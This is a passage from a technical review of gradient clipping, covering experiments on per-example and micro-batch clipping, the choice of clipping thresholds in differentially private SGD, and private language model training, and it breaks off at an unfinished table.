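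Linear models trained with clipping on CIFAR-10 photographs and Wikipedia text (Wikitext2) also followed the loss curves that the theory predicted. But the theory leaves out two complications that matter in deep networks. It assumes Gaussian inputs with mean zero, so the expected clipped gradient keeps the direction of the true gradient even when the label noise is lopsided. In other settings clipping can change that direction, which makes it risky. Also, in the theory an error far beyond the usual range almost always comes from a bad label, while in a deep network it may come from a rare, correctly labelled example that the model has yet to learn.

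### AlexNet on small photographs

Nobile and Grohs ran the most direct test of per-example clipping in ordinary training. They trained AlexNet on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images for 300 passes through the data, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and batches of 64. They tried three learning rates (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001) and four thresholds between 1 and 45 for both kinds of clipping.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training time | Validation accuracy after 119 minutes |
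|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 81.0% | 58.0% | 119 min | 58.9% |
| Batch clipping, C = 15 | 81.2% | 58.8% | 122 min | 58.9% |
| Per-example clipping, C = 45 | 88.9% | 64.6% | 162 min | 64.4% |

Per-example clipping took about a third longer, even with ghost clipping, but it was well ahead by the time the unclipped run finished. It passed 60% validation accuracy after about 22 minutes, while the other methods never reached 59%. Its higher training accuracy suggests that the cap helped the optimiser fit the data rather than only preventing overfitting. Clipping also helped with other thresholds. With C = 30, validation accuracy was 63.5%, more than four points above both alternatives. Thresholds that grew within each batch, as in the convergence theory, gave 58.5 to 59.4% after 40 passes, compared with 60.2% for a constant threshold and 57.4% for no clipping.

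Nobile and Grohs attribute the gain to a few examples with very large gradients. Capping those gradients makes the direction of each step less noisy. The failure of batch clipping fits this explanation, because lowering the batch threshold can shorten a noisy step but can't make its direction more accurate.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Each result comes from a single run, although the six-point gap is much larger than the usual differences between repeated runs on CIFAR-100. The learning rates tested were a factor of ten apart, and 0.01 was best for all three methods. Marshall's test compares each method at its own best rate, but the best rate for unclipped training may lie between two of the rates tested. The paper also reports no learning-rate decay. Lowering the rate late in training reduces noise even without clipping, so it might have closed part of the gap.

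AlexNet is an unusual choice for a current test. It dates from 2012 and lacks the normalisation layers that help keep gradients in a steady range in newer image classifiers. This experiment doesn't show whether newer networks would gain as much.

### GPT-2 and accumulated gradients

The same method was less useful for GPT-2, a language model. Nobile and Grohs found that the extra computing time outweighed the improvement, and they called the method impractical for that task.

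Nobile and Grohs then tried clipping the gradient from each group of eight sequences separately, which takes much less computation. Each batch consisted of 64 groups, or about 500,000 tokens. Several guides advise clipping only the gradient accumulated over the whole batch, because clipping each group biases the gradient. To compare the two methods, Nobile and Grohs trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on OpenWebText for 5,000 steps with the AdamW optimiser, using a threshold of 1 for both.

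| Peak learning rate | Loss, clipping once per batch | Loss, clipping each group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 3.3495 | 3.3405 | 0.0090 |
| 0.0008 | 3.3114 | 3.3059 | 0.0055 |
| 0.0010 | 3.2922 | 3.2830 | 0.0092 |

Clipping each group gave a lower validation loss at all three learning rates and increased training time on one GPU by about 1.3%. Reducing the loss by 0.009 lowers perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among) by a little under 1%. The evidence is weak because each setting was run only once. If the differences were due to chance, clipping each group would still give a lower loss in all three comparisons one time in eight.

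The learning rate affected the loss more than the choice of clipping method did. Raising it from 0.0006 to 0.0010 lowered the loss by about 0.057 under either kind of clipping, six times the largest gain from clipping each group. Both methods did best at the highest rate tested, so the best rate for each may be higher. The bias added by clipping before accumulation is complete caused no visible harm in this experiment, which is evidence against the advice never to do it.

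### Clipping small groups in speech, vision and language

Wang tested micro-batch clipping on larger models, using an adaptive threshold equal to the norm of the shortest group-average gradient. This scales all the group averages to the same length, so the method effectively normalises them. An earlier study of speech recognition had found that this variant performed about as well as a threshold chosen by hand.

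The speech experiment fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter model on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, with batches of 512. The table gives the percentage of words the model got wrong, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

| Method | Clean recordings | Noisier recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 1.93 ± 0.04 | 3.99 ± 0.01 |
| Groups of 1 | 2.40 ± 0.13 | 4.86 ± 0.24 |
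| Groups of 4 | 1.85 ± 0.07 | 3.80 ± 0.05 |
| One group of 512 | 1.94 ± 0.00 | 4.03 ± 0.03 |

With a single group of 512, the threshold equals the length of the only group average, so the method changes nothing. The slightly higher error rates in that row are therefore better read as a measure of random variation between identical methods, although Wang counts them as a deterioration. By that standard, the gain from groups of four on the noisier recordings (0.19 points) is probably real, while the gain on clean recordings (0.08) is about the size of the random variation. Wang chose each run's checkpoint by its score on the noisier test recordings, so the absolute error rates are somewhat too low.

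The largest gain was in vision. DeiT-B, a vision transformer, rose from 81.8% to 83.3% accuracy when trained from scratch on ImageNet with batches of 4,096 split into groups of 32. The share of images with the right class among the model's top five guesses rose from 95.8% to 96.8%. Wang reports no repeat runs for this experiment, and 1.5 points is a large improvement for a change to the optimiser alone, so a replication would be valuable.

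Wang fine-tuned a T5 model on SuperGLUE, a set of eight reading and reasoning tasks, with groups of 16. Capping raised average accuracy, weighted by task size, only slightly, from 85.9% to 86.0%. The largest task, ReCoRD, gained 0.4 points, while most of the small ones lost accuracy. When the model trained on ReCoRD alone, capping raised accuracy from 84.5% to 84.8%. Wang concluded that the method suits noisy data from a single domain and advised against using it for unbalanced mixtures.

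### The "dragger" explanation

Wang explains these results with "draggers", examples whose gradients slow down training. In the theory, a share q of the examples are draggers. Their gradients are perpendicular to the useful ones, and each is at least h times as long as the true gradient. Clipping limits how far draggers can move the parameters in those perpendicular directions. An example may be a dragger at one stage of training and useful at another, so Wang describes clipping as a flexible form of data pruning (removing unhelpful examples from a data set).

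For groups of m examples and useful gradients with spread s, the theorem bounds the smallest gradient norm that training reaches in T steps by

s/((q√m − √(q(1 − q)))·(1 + h)) + a term that shrinks as 1/√T

The corresponding bound for unclipped training with draggers shrinks only as T^(−1/4), but it approaches zero. In this theory, clipping therefore speeds up convergence but leaves a permanent error, and a good group size keeps that error small.

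The theorem applies only when q is at least 1/(m + 1). For groups of one, at least half of all examples would have to be draggers, so the theorem gives no guarantee in any ordinary case. This is consistent with the poor result for groups of one but doesn't predict it. For groups of four, the size that worked best in speech, at least a fifth of the examples would have to be draggers. Even if a quarter are, the permanent error is about 15·s/(1 + h), which is a very weak guarantee unless h is large.

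The formula also doesn't easily explain why larger groups would ever do worse, since the permanent error falls as m grows. Wang argues that h shrinks in larger groups. To check this, Wang planted artificial recordings called canaries in the speech data to serve as draggers. Their gradients were close to perpendicular to those of normal recordings, as the theory assumes. The ratio of average gradient norms fell from 6.18 with groups of 1 to 5.74 with groups of 4 and 4.42 with one group of 512, which Wang takes as support.

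However, the paper defines this ratio as the norm for normal recordings divided by the norm for canaries, which is the inverse of h. By that definition, the canaries had much shorter gradients than normal recordings, and h rose with group size instead of falling. If the definition is a mistake and the ratio is really h, then h did fall with group size, but far too little. From groups of 4 to groups of 512, 1 + h would fall by about 20% while √m grows more than elevenfold. Wang acknowledges that the measured change can't offset the effect of group size in the formula.

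A simpler explanation doesn't require a separate class of harmful examples. Scaling every example's gradient to the same length discards all the information in the lengths, and it can turn the average away from the true gradient when the noise is lopsided. Averaging four examples before normalising cancels some of the noise, so each group's direction is more reliable and equal weighting does less damage. Putting all 512 examples in one group removes that damage, but also any benefit from limiting outliers. An intermediate group size can therefore work best.

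This explanation also shows why the poor result for groups of one does not mean that per-example clipping works poorly in general. Wang's threshold was the smallest of 512 gradient norms at every step, so it shortened almost every gradient. Nobile and Grohs used a threshold that left about 53 of the 64 examples in an AlexNet batch unchanged.

### Robot control with exploding gradients

The strongest evidence for a per-example cap comes from training robots in simulation. *∇PO* (2026) describes a method that teaches a simulated humanoid to copy recorded human movements. The method differentiates through the simulation's physics to compute how a small change in each action would affect later reward, then adjusts the control network accordingly. Each batch contains 131,072 actions, from 2,048 simulations of 64 steps each.

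When a foot grazes the ground or two body parts touch, a tiny change in an action can have an enormous calculated effect. Backpropagating through many time steps multiplies these effects, much as in recurrent networks. In one batch, a single action had a gradient 2.2 billion times as long as the median, although 99.9% of the gradients in these batches stayed in a normal range. Batch clipping fails here because scaling down the whole batch to control one outlier shrinks all the other gradients to almost nothing.

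The method therefore caps each action's gradient at three times the batch median. This gradient is taken with respect to the action, which has only 29 numbers (one per joint), rather than the network's parameters. Capping it takes little compute, but doesn't set a fixed limit on how far one sample can move the parameters.

The table compares runs with and without the cap. Scores are out of 1, and a robot that falls early in a recording gets no credit for the rest. The first three rows use exact derivatives of the simulator, and the last uses a neural network trained to imitate the simulator.

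| Setting | With the cap | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Final method, after 54 minutes | 0.897 | 0.058 |
| Earlier version A, after 1.65 hours | 0.862 | 0.570 in two runs, third run diverged |
| Earlier version B, after 1.63 hours | 0.871 | All three runs diverged |
| Learned simulator, after 90 minutes | 0.868 | 0.859 |

Without the per-example cap, every run of the final method collapsed within about 100 updates, even though the network's overall gradient was still capped. The robot fell in nearly all of the 40 recordings. The method made the collapse worse because it divides all the action gradients by their root-mean-square size, so one very large outlier shrinks every other sample's contribution. SHAC, a different algorithm, clips the overall gradient but doesn't do this division. It levelled off at 0.817 when the team removed a built-in check that had stopped its training within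 minutes. The full ∇PO method levelled off at 0.929, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

Having a cap mattered much more than where it was set. In an earlier version, caps of 1, 3, 10 and 30 times the median gave scores of 0.853, 0.869, 0.849 and 0.849 after an hour and a half, while all three uncapped runs diverged. A cap relative to the median also adapts as gradients grow or shrink during training, much like the schedule that Marshall and colleagues proposed. Unlike Wang's minimum, the median of thousands of gradients hardly changes when one of them changes.

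With the learned simulator, training worked without the cap but was mostly faster with it. The cap cut the time to reach a score of 0.84 from 22 minutes to 11, and the time to reach 0.86 from 68 minutes to 51, but it increased the time to reach 0.82 from 9 minutes to nearly 11. When compared on the same control network, the learned and exact simulators both produced outliers of about 1,000 times the median.

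### Why the results differ

How much capping helps depends largely on how extreme the longest gradients are and whether they contain useful information. In the robot experiments, the outliers are enormous and nearly useless, because the calculated effect of an action near a grazing contact holds only for very small changes. A cap there removes almost all of the noise and barely slows progress, which is the case where μ²/ν is far above 1. AlexNet's long gradients were less extreme but common enough to disturb most batches.

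Language-model training averages out much of this unevenness before a cap can act. In the GPT-2 experiment, the loss for each sequence is a mean over roughly 1,000 tokens, and the batch then averages 512 sequences. Large batches reduce noise with or without a cap, which leaves less for the cap to remove. The optimiser may also matter. AdamW already limits how far an unusually large gradient can move each parameter, whereas the AlexNet runs used plain momentum. This is a guess, because no experiment here varied only the optimiser.

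In the RoBERTa fine-tuning experiment by Gollapudi and colleagues, per-example clipping of ordinary gradients scored slightly above no clipping and slightly below batch clipping. This result and the small gains for GPT-2 and T5 suggest that a large benefit in language modelling is unlikely at these scales, although these models are small by current standards. A stronger test would use a finely spaced range of learning rates for each method, repeat the runs, and compare the methods at equal numbers of tokens and at equal computing time.

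The threshold is the other main difference. Capping a minority of long gradients worked for AlexNet, while equalising all gradients hurt the speech model. The effect was milder in the robot experiments, where a cap at the median, which shortens half the gradients, did slightly worse than a cap at three times the median.

Marshall's factors could provide a rough check before a long training run, using norms that per-example clipping software already computes. The share of examples below the threshold estimates μ, and the ratio of the mean squared norm after clipping to that before clipping estimates ν. For AlexNet, μ would be about 53/64, or 0.83, so the cap passes the speed test if it removes more than 31% of the mean squared gradient norm.

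The averages that Nobile and Grohs published can't be used to tell whether it did. If the 11 long gradients in a batch had norms of 90 and the other 53 had norms of 20, μ²/ν would be 1.7. If the long ones had norms of only 55, the ratio would be 0.86, and the same cap would slow training down. The estimate of μ is exact only for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, so in a deep network the check can help choose which thresholds to try but can't replace comparing actual runs.

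## Use in differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record in a data set can change the outcome of a computation. A randomised training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one example and any set S of possible trained models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

When ε is small, someone studying the finished model can't tell with much confidence whether a particular example was in the training data. One example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.65 at ε = 0.5, by 7.4 at ε = 2 and by about 3,000 at ε = 8, so the formal guarantee at ε = 8 is weak. The parameter δ allows for rare failures of this guarantee, and researchers usually set it to at most about one divided by the number of training examples.

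### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD achieves this guarantee by adding noise to every update:

1. Draw a batch by including each example independently with probability q. The expected batch size is B.
2. Compute the gradient g_i of each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to norm C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
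6. Divide by B and pass the result to the optimiser, which updates the parameters.

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) notes that DP-SGD with no noise (σ = 0) and no clipping (unlimited C) is ordinary training. The divisor B is constant because the number of examples actually drawn depends on whether a particular example is among them, and dividing by that number would let one example change the weight of all the others. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) treats the version that divides by the number drawn as a separate mechanism.

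Adding one example to a batch changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most the clipping threshold C, a bound called the sensitivity. Only the noise along the direction of that change helps hide it, and this noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σC. An observer who knows everything else about the step must therefore distinguish two normal distributions whose means are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart. At σ = 1, if the example was equally likely to be included or left out, the observer's best guess is right at most 69% of the time.

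Without the cap, if the noise had a standard deviation of 1, an example with a gradient of norm 100 would move the sum by 100 standard deviations, and an observer could almost always tell whether that example was in the batch. More noise could hide that gradient, but no fixed amount would hide every gradient, because ordinary networks have no upper limit on gradient length. Capping only the batch average at the same threshold would require about B times as much noise in the average, where B is the batch size, because one extreme example could still reverse the average.

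Each step reveals a little more about the data, and software called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all T steps. *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* gives an approximate rule for small ε: the noise multiplier σ must be at least a constant times q√(T·log(1/δ))/ε. Halving ε or taking four times as many steps therefore doubles the minimum σ. The privacy target does not determine the clipping threshold C, which does not appear in the rule.

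### What the threshold can change

Dividing the noisy sum by C shows how the threshold affects training. The noise then has standard deviation σ for any C, and example i contributes

g_i · min(1/C, 1/‖g_i‖)

Suppose the clipped gradients and the noise are both divided by the clipping threshold C. If every gradient is longer than C, each example contributes a vector of length 1, so C affects neither the signal nor the noise. If C is above every gradient norm, raising it shrinks every contribution while the noise stays the same.

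Lowering the clipping threshold C increases the contributions of gradients shorter than C, measured as fractions of C, and leaves those of longer gradients at 1. For example, gradients of norm 10 and 1 contribute 1 and 0.1 when C = 10, but 1 and 1 when C = 1. Because the privacy noise scales with C, a lower threshold never weakens an example relative to the noise. If the learning rate is raised to compensate for the smaller steps, lowering C does harm only by giving short gradients more weight relative to long ones, which matters when the short gradients point in unhelpful directions.

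### The threshold that minimises error

Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, derived the threshold that brings the noisy clipped sum closest to the raw sum for a given batch. Let G be the sum of the gradients longer than C, and let U be the sum of the same gradients after scaling each to length 1. Clipping replaces G with C·U, so it removes G − C·U. With d trained parameters, the noise has an expected squared length of C²σ²d. Together these give

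expected squared error = C²σ²d + ‖G − C·U‖²

The derivative with respect to C is 2Cσ²d − 2⟨U, G⟩ + 2C‖U‖². Setting it to zero gives

C = ⟨U, G⟩/(‖U‖² + σ²d)

G and U depend on which gradients are longer than C, so the best threshold either satisfies this equation for the gradients it clips or equals the norm of one of the gradients.

Suppose 100 gradients of norm 10 all point the same way and the rest are shorter than 1, with σ = 1 and 10,000 parameters. Then G has length 1,000 and U has length 100, so C = 100,000/(10,000 + 10,000) = 5.

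| Threshold | Squared error from clipping | Squared error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810,000 | 10,000 | 820,000 |
| 2.5 | 562,500 | 62,500 | 625,000 |
| 5 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| 7.5 | 62,500 | 562,500 | 625,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

For m aligned gradients of norm r, the formula becomes C = r·m²/(m² + σ²d). If stronger privacy doubles σ, the best threshold in the example falls from 5 to 2. It would stay at 5 if the long gradients also grew from norm 10 to 25, or if there were 200 of them instead of 100. Alignment matters even more. If the 100 gradients were perpendicular, the best threshold at the original σ would be about 0.1, provided that the other gradients had norms below that.

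Rehn and colleagues also showed that a smaller squared error increases the guaranteed drop in the loss, using the same argument as Nobile and Grohs. They don't recommend setting C with the formula during training, because the formula uses the private gradients and would need its own privacy protection.

The formula also assumes a fixed learning rate. In the example, for any threshold C up to 10, the long gradients add up to a vector of length 100 after division by C, and the noise has length about 100. Tuning the learning rate could therefore remove most of the differences in the table, and any that remained would come from the short gradients.

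### Stronger privacy and larger thresholds

Practitioners usually choose a small threshold. Bu and colleagues noted that many of the best private results on language and vision tasks used thresholds between 0.1 and 1. Rehn and colleagues describe a common recipe, from a 2023 paper by Natalia Ponomareva and colleagues, in which practitioners train without noise, find the smallest threshold that only slightly lowers performance, and use it for private training. For the same gradients, stronger privacy would call for an even smaller threshold.

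In most of their experiments, Rehn and colleagues found the opposite. They fine-tuned two vision transformers, ViT-Tiny with 5 million parameters and ViT-Base with 85 million, training only the classification layer and the scale and shift of the normalisation layers. Their main data set was SUN397, about 87,000 photographs of 397 kinds of scene. For each threshold between 0.1 and 42, they tuned the learning rate and batch size, then averaged the results of five runs, each with eight passes through the data.

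With ViT-Tiny, the best threshold was larger under tight privacy than under loose privacy. At ε = 0.25, it was also larger for ViT-Tiny than for the more capable ViT-Base. In a second experiment on SUN397, using LoRA, ViT-Tiny at ε = 1 did best with thresholds around 10. ViT-Base at ε = 8 did best with a small threshold, though its accuracy barely varied with the threshold. This comparison changed both the model and the privacy level, so it can't separate their effects. A text-classification test with DistilBERT changed only the privacy level. The best threshold was again larger at ε = 1 than at ε = 8, but the differences in accuracy were small.

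Rehn and colleagues attribute the result to longer gradients. On SUN397, they found that gradients grow longer as ε falls, because the noise keeps the model from learning examples that it would otherwise find easy. In their formula, longer gradients raise the best threshold and can outweigh the effect of the larger σ. Because they tune the learning rate, the relative weights of examples matter at least as much as this effect. A higher threshold gives the examples that the model has yet to learn more weight relative to the easy ones, which also affects how evenly accuracy is spread across classes.

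The pattern did not hold when all the parameters were trained, 50 to 200 times as many as before. Gradients were much longer, and both easy and hard tasks did best with large thresholds, among tested values of up to 75. With more noise, the best threshold was slightly smaller, in line with the usual advice.

Raising the threshold C does not always help when privacy is strong (small ε). *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) tested two private methods for training a model on people's preferences at ε = 1. Doubling or quadrupling the threshold made both methods substantially worse in the paper's most conservative setting. This doesn't contradict Rehn's result, which concerns how the best threshold changes between privacy levels.

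### Estimating the threshold during training

The best threshold can also change during training, as gradients grow or shrink. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) sets the threshold to a chosen quantile of the norms, such as the median, and estimates that quantile privately throughout training.

The quantile method was developed for federated learning, in which phones or other devices train on their own data and send a server only the resulting change in the parameters. It clips each user's change instead of each example's gradient. If each example is capped at C, a user with 50 messages in a batch can move the sum by up to 50C. Capping the user's whole contribution limits the move to C, so the privacy guarantee covers everything that person supplied. The method also works for single examples if each user has only one.

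After each round, the server computes b, the share of updates no longer than C, adds noise to it, and sets

C ← C·exp(−0.2·(b − γ))

where γ is the target quantile, 0.5 for the median. If every update is too long, b is 0 and the threshold rises by about 10% per round, so it grows tenfold in under 25 rounds. Andrew and colleagues started it at 0.1 because a threshold that is too high at first adds a lot of noise, while one that is too low corrects itself quickly.

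The extra privacy loss is small because the server needs only one yes-or-no answer from each user. With 100 users per round and an overall noise multiplier of 1, the noise on the updates must rise by only 0.5%.

The team compared the method with fixed thresholds on six federated tasks. Clipping at the median did as well as the best fixed threshold on five. The useful range differed greatly between tasks, so the team tested fixed thresholds from 0.22 to 0.95 on one and from 16 to 135 on another. A default such as C = 1 would be far too low for the second.

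A quantile is a poor choice of threshold when the norms fall into two separate groups, which Rehn and colleagues say is common under strong privacy. For example, if 60% of the norms are near 0.1 and 40% are near 20, the median is near 0.1. If the proportions swap, the median jumps to about 20, although the gradients have changed much less than the threshold. *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) also found that the best quantile varied widely between heavy-tailed data sets, and that no fixed quantile balanced bias and variance well in general. With this method, choosing γ replaces choosing C, which is often easier, but the best γ still depends on the data.

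*DP-MacAdam* (2026) describes an earlier method, AdaClip, that adapts to each coordinate. AdaClip subtracts a running estimate of the mean gradient, divides each coordinate by its own scale, and caps the resulting vector's norm at 1. After adding noise, it reverses the scaling, so coordinates that vary more receive more noise. Andrew and colleagues point out that AdaClip has its own hard-to-tune setting.

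### Giving every example the same length

Automatic clipping replaces each gradient g_i with g_i/(‖g_i‖ + r), where r is a positive constant, so there is no threshold to set. Each scaled gradient has a norm below 1, so the same noise gives the same privacy guarantee as ordinary clipping with a threshold of 1. Bu and colleagues compared the two methods by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base at ε = 3 on three text-classification tasks. With a tuned learning rate, automatic clipping came within 0.4 percentage points of ordinary clipping with the best of five thresholds on each task. It also needed a fifth as many tuning runs, which matters because tuning on private data leaks information too.

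This does not remove the search entirely. *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* criticises the method for moving the choice to the learning rate, which researchers usually tune without privacy protection. Normalisation is also close to clipping with a very small threshold, so Rehn and colleagues expected it to do worst on hard tasks. They tested it with ViT-Tiny on SUN397, CIFAR-100 and Cassava, a set of about 6,000 photographs of diseased plants. The accuracies below are averages over classes and three runs.

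| Data set | ε | Automatic clipping | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 0.5 | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| SUN397 | 8 | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Cassava | 0.5 | 60.4% | 63.7% |
| Cassava | 8 | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 78.1% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 84.6% | 84.7% |

The gap was largest on the two harder data sets under strong privacy, where the worst run with a tuned threshold beat the best run with automatic clipping. On CIFAR-100 the gap was half a point or less. The comparison somewhat favours the tuned threshold, because each ε covers only one run and excludes the extra runs used to tune C.

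DP-PSAC, the method in *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping*, addresses a different weakness, the huge weight that normalisation gives to very short gradients. It replaces each gradient with

g_i/(‖g_i‖ + r/(‖g_i‖ + r))

Like automatic clipping, DP-PSAC shrinks long gradients to about length 1, but it leaves very short ones almost unchanged. With r = 0.1, automatic clipping multiplies a gradient of norm 0.01 by 9.1, while DP-PSAC multiplies it by 1.09. At norm 10, both multiply by about 0.1. DP-PSAC's largest factor is 1.9, which it applies to gradients of norm 0.22.

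Longer training can't remove all of the error. In theory, DP-PSAC reduces the part that remains from order 1/r to order 1/√r. In practice the gains were small. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, DP-PSAC reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for automatic clipping and 86.2% for DP-SGD. On imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the accuracies were 64.0%, 63.4% and 63.7%, in the same order. DP-PSAC treats long gradients almost exactly as normalisation does, so it probably doesn't help much when most gradients are long, as on Rehn's hard tasks.

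### Feeding the clipped part back

All these methods still change the balance between examples, so their updates can be biased. Error feedback keeps a record of what clipping removed and adds it to later steps. Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias*, built a private version called DiceSGD. It stores a vector e, which starts at zero, and at each step computes

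v = (average of the gradients clipped at C₁) + (e clipped at C₂)

e ← e + (average of the raw gradients) − v

Each step changes the parameters by −η times v plus noise. When training settles, v averages zero. The stored vector must also stay constant, which requires the raw gradients to have the same average as v, so the true gradient must be zero too.

In the earlier example with the data 0, 0 and 3 and a threshold of 0.5, the clipped gradients average 1/6 at the mean, so ordinary clipped training can't settle there. DiceSGD can settle at the mean once e reaches −1/6, because that cancels the bias.

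The stored vector, e, contains unclipped information about individual examples, so DiceSGD keeps it secret and caps it before each use. One example can still influence many later steps through e, and the method needs a constant factor more noise than DP-SGD. Its developers describe the thresholds, C₁ and C₂, as independent of the problem, but their convergence theorem requires C₂ to be at least 3C₁ plus a term that depends on how much the gradients vary. In their experiments, C₂ = C₁ usually worked best.

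The measured gains were large. The table shows test accuracy after fine-tuning a small vision transformer at ε = 2.

| Data set | Threshold | DP-SGD | DiceSGD | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 95.2% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 94.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 79.0% | 86.3% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 78.9% | 86.5% | 92.0% |

When GPT-2 was trained to turn restaurant data into sentences, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written text, rose from 56.8 to 62.6 at ε = 8. The score without privacy was 70.4. For the image tasks, the team tried only three learning rates, each ten times the last, so some of the advantage may come from a poorly tuned baseline.

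Clip21, an earlier form of error feedback, keeps a running estimate of each participant's gradient in federated learning. At each step, it clips the difference between the new gradient and the estimate, then adds the result to the estimate. Ordinary clipping with C = 1 stalls when two participants hold the data points −3 and 3. With Clip21, each estimate can move by up to 1 per step, so both soon catch up with the true gradients and clipping no longer has any effect.

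This works only with exact gradients. Islamov, Horváth and colleagues proved in *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates and Differential Privacy* (2025) that it can fail on a simple quadratic loss when each gradient comes from a random sample. The differences then never settle below the clipping threshold, and adding more participants didn't help in their simulation. Their method averages gradients over time on each device to reduce sampling noise, and again on the server to reduce privacy noise. It converges however much the participants' data differ, but the proof excludes the heavy-tailed gradients that make clipping attractive in ordinary training.

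*Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) reduces the bias without storing what clipping removed. Before clipping, the method stretches or shrinks the gradient along different directions, using scales learned from earlier noisy gradients, which adds no privacy loss. Its convergence bound still contains a clipping error, whose size depends on how well the scales match the gradients.

### Private training of language models

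The noise added for privacy changes which models are worth training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They clipped at C = 1 in every run, which shortened most gradients. They also divided the noisy sum of gradients by C so that the threshold had less effect on the best learning rate. From these runs they predicted the loss for other combinations of model size, training length and noise.

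The noise enters their predictions through the noise-batch ratio, σ/B, which is the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient when C = 1. Doubling the batch at the same σ halves this ratio, but it also doubles each example's chance of being in the batch, so σ may have to rise to keep the same privacy guarantee. Private training therefore benefits from very large batches up to a point, after which further gains need more data or a larger ε.

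Large batches leave less computing power for large models. With 10²² arithmetic operations and data from 100 million people, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is typically between 1,000 and 100,000, rather than the usual 20 without privacy. More computing power eventually stops helping. At ε = 1 with the same data, the loss levels off at around 10²⁰ operations and 114 million parameters.

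Every run used batches of 1,024, so these predictions assume that batch size affects the loss almost entirely through the noise-batch ratio. Rehn and colleagues found a limit to the benefit of large batches in fine-tuning, where the number of passes through the data is fixed and larger batches leave fewer steps. Under strong privacy, moderate batches could then do better than very large ones.

Google applied the scaling approach to *VaultGemma* (2025), an open language model with a billion parameters that it trained with differential privacy from the start. Training took 100,000 steps at ε ≤ 2, with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch. The model therefore trained on roughly 53,000 tokens per parameter, well within the range that McKenna's team predicted. The published settings don't include the clipping threshold C, but for any value of C, the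 noise in the average gradient had a length of about 4% of C, because the large batch offset the noise in a billion coordinates.

The table gives scores on easy science questions (ARC-E), choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and general knowledge (TriviaQA).

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B, not private | GPT-2, 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
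| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team compares VaultGemma's performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy may account for only part of the performance gap between it and Gemma 3, which also has a newer design and training recipe. In tests on about a million training passages, the team found no memorised text in VaultGemma but found some in every non-private Gemma model.

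The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a whole document or a person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. For seven copies of a sequence, the general rule for groups of records guarantees only ε = 14, with a much larger δ. Someone whose details appear in many documents also has weaker protection than the single-sequence guarantee suggests.

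*JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines, using the same software library it used for VaultGemma. Published clipping thresholds are still mostly fixed and small. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) used C = 1 for four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, including VaultGemma. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) used C = 0.5 to fine-tune GPT-2 Medium on the Enron emails, with batches of 100 users. It used lower thresholds, 0.01 for the Enron emails and 0.2 for mathematical web pages, when privately choosing how to mix public data sets for pretraining.

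## How the threshold should scale with model size

Researchers usually tune settings on small models, where each run takes less compute, and reuse them on large ones. Reusing the clipping threshold works only if gradients stay about the same length as the model grows. If they get longer, a threshold that shortened one gradient in ten on the small model may shorten nearly all of them on the large one.

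### The √d rule for linear regression

In linear regression, the gradient for one example is the error times the input. An input with d independent coordinates of variance 1 has a norm of about √d, so an error of 1 gives a gradient norm of about 10 when d = 100 and about 100 when d = 10,000. A threshold of C clips every example whose error is larger than about C/√d. If C is fixed, this cutoff shrinks as d grows, until clipping affects almost every example.

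Marshall and colleagues hold the cut-off steady by making C proportional to √d. They also make the learning rate η proportional to 1/d, because the average progress from a step grows with η while the damage from random scatter grows with η²d. The number of training steps must then grow in proportion to d. If the problems are otherwise alike, the loss curves for different sizes approach a single curve when plotted against steps divided by d, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly as log(d)/√d.

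Suppose d rises fourfold, from 1,000 to 4,000, and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

| | d = 1,000, C = 31.6 | d = 4,000, C = 31.6 | d = 4,000, C = 63.2 |
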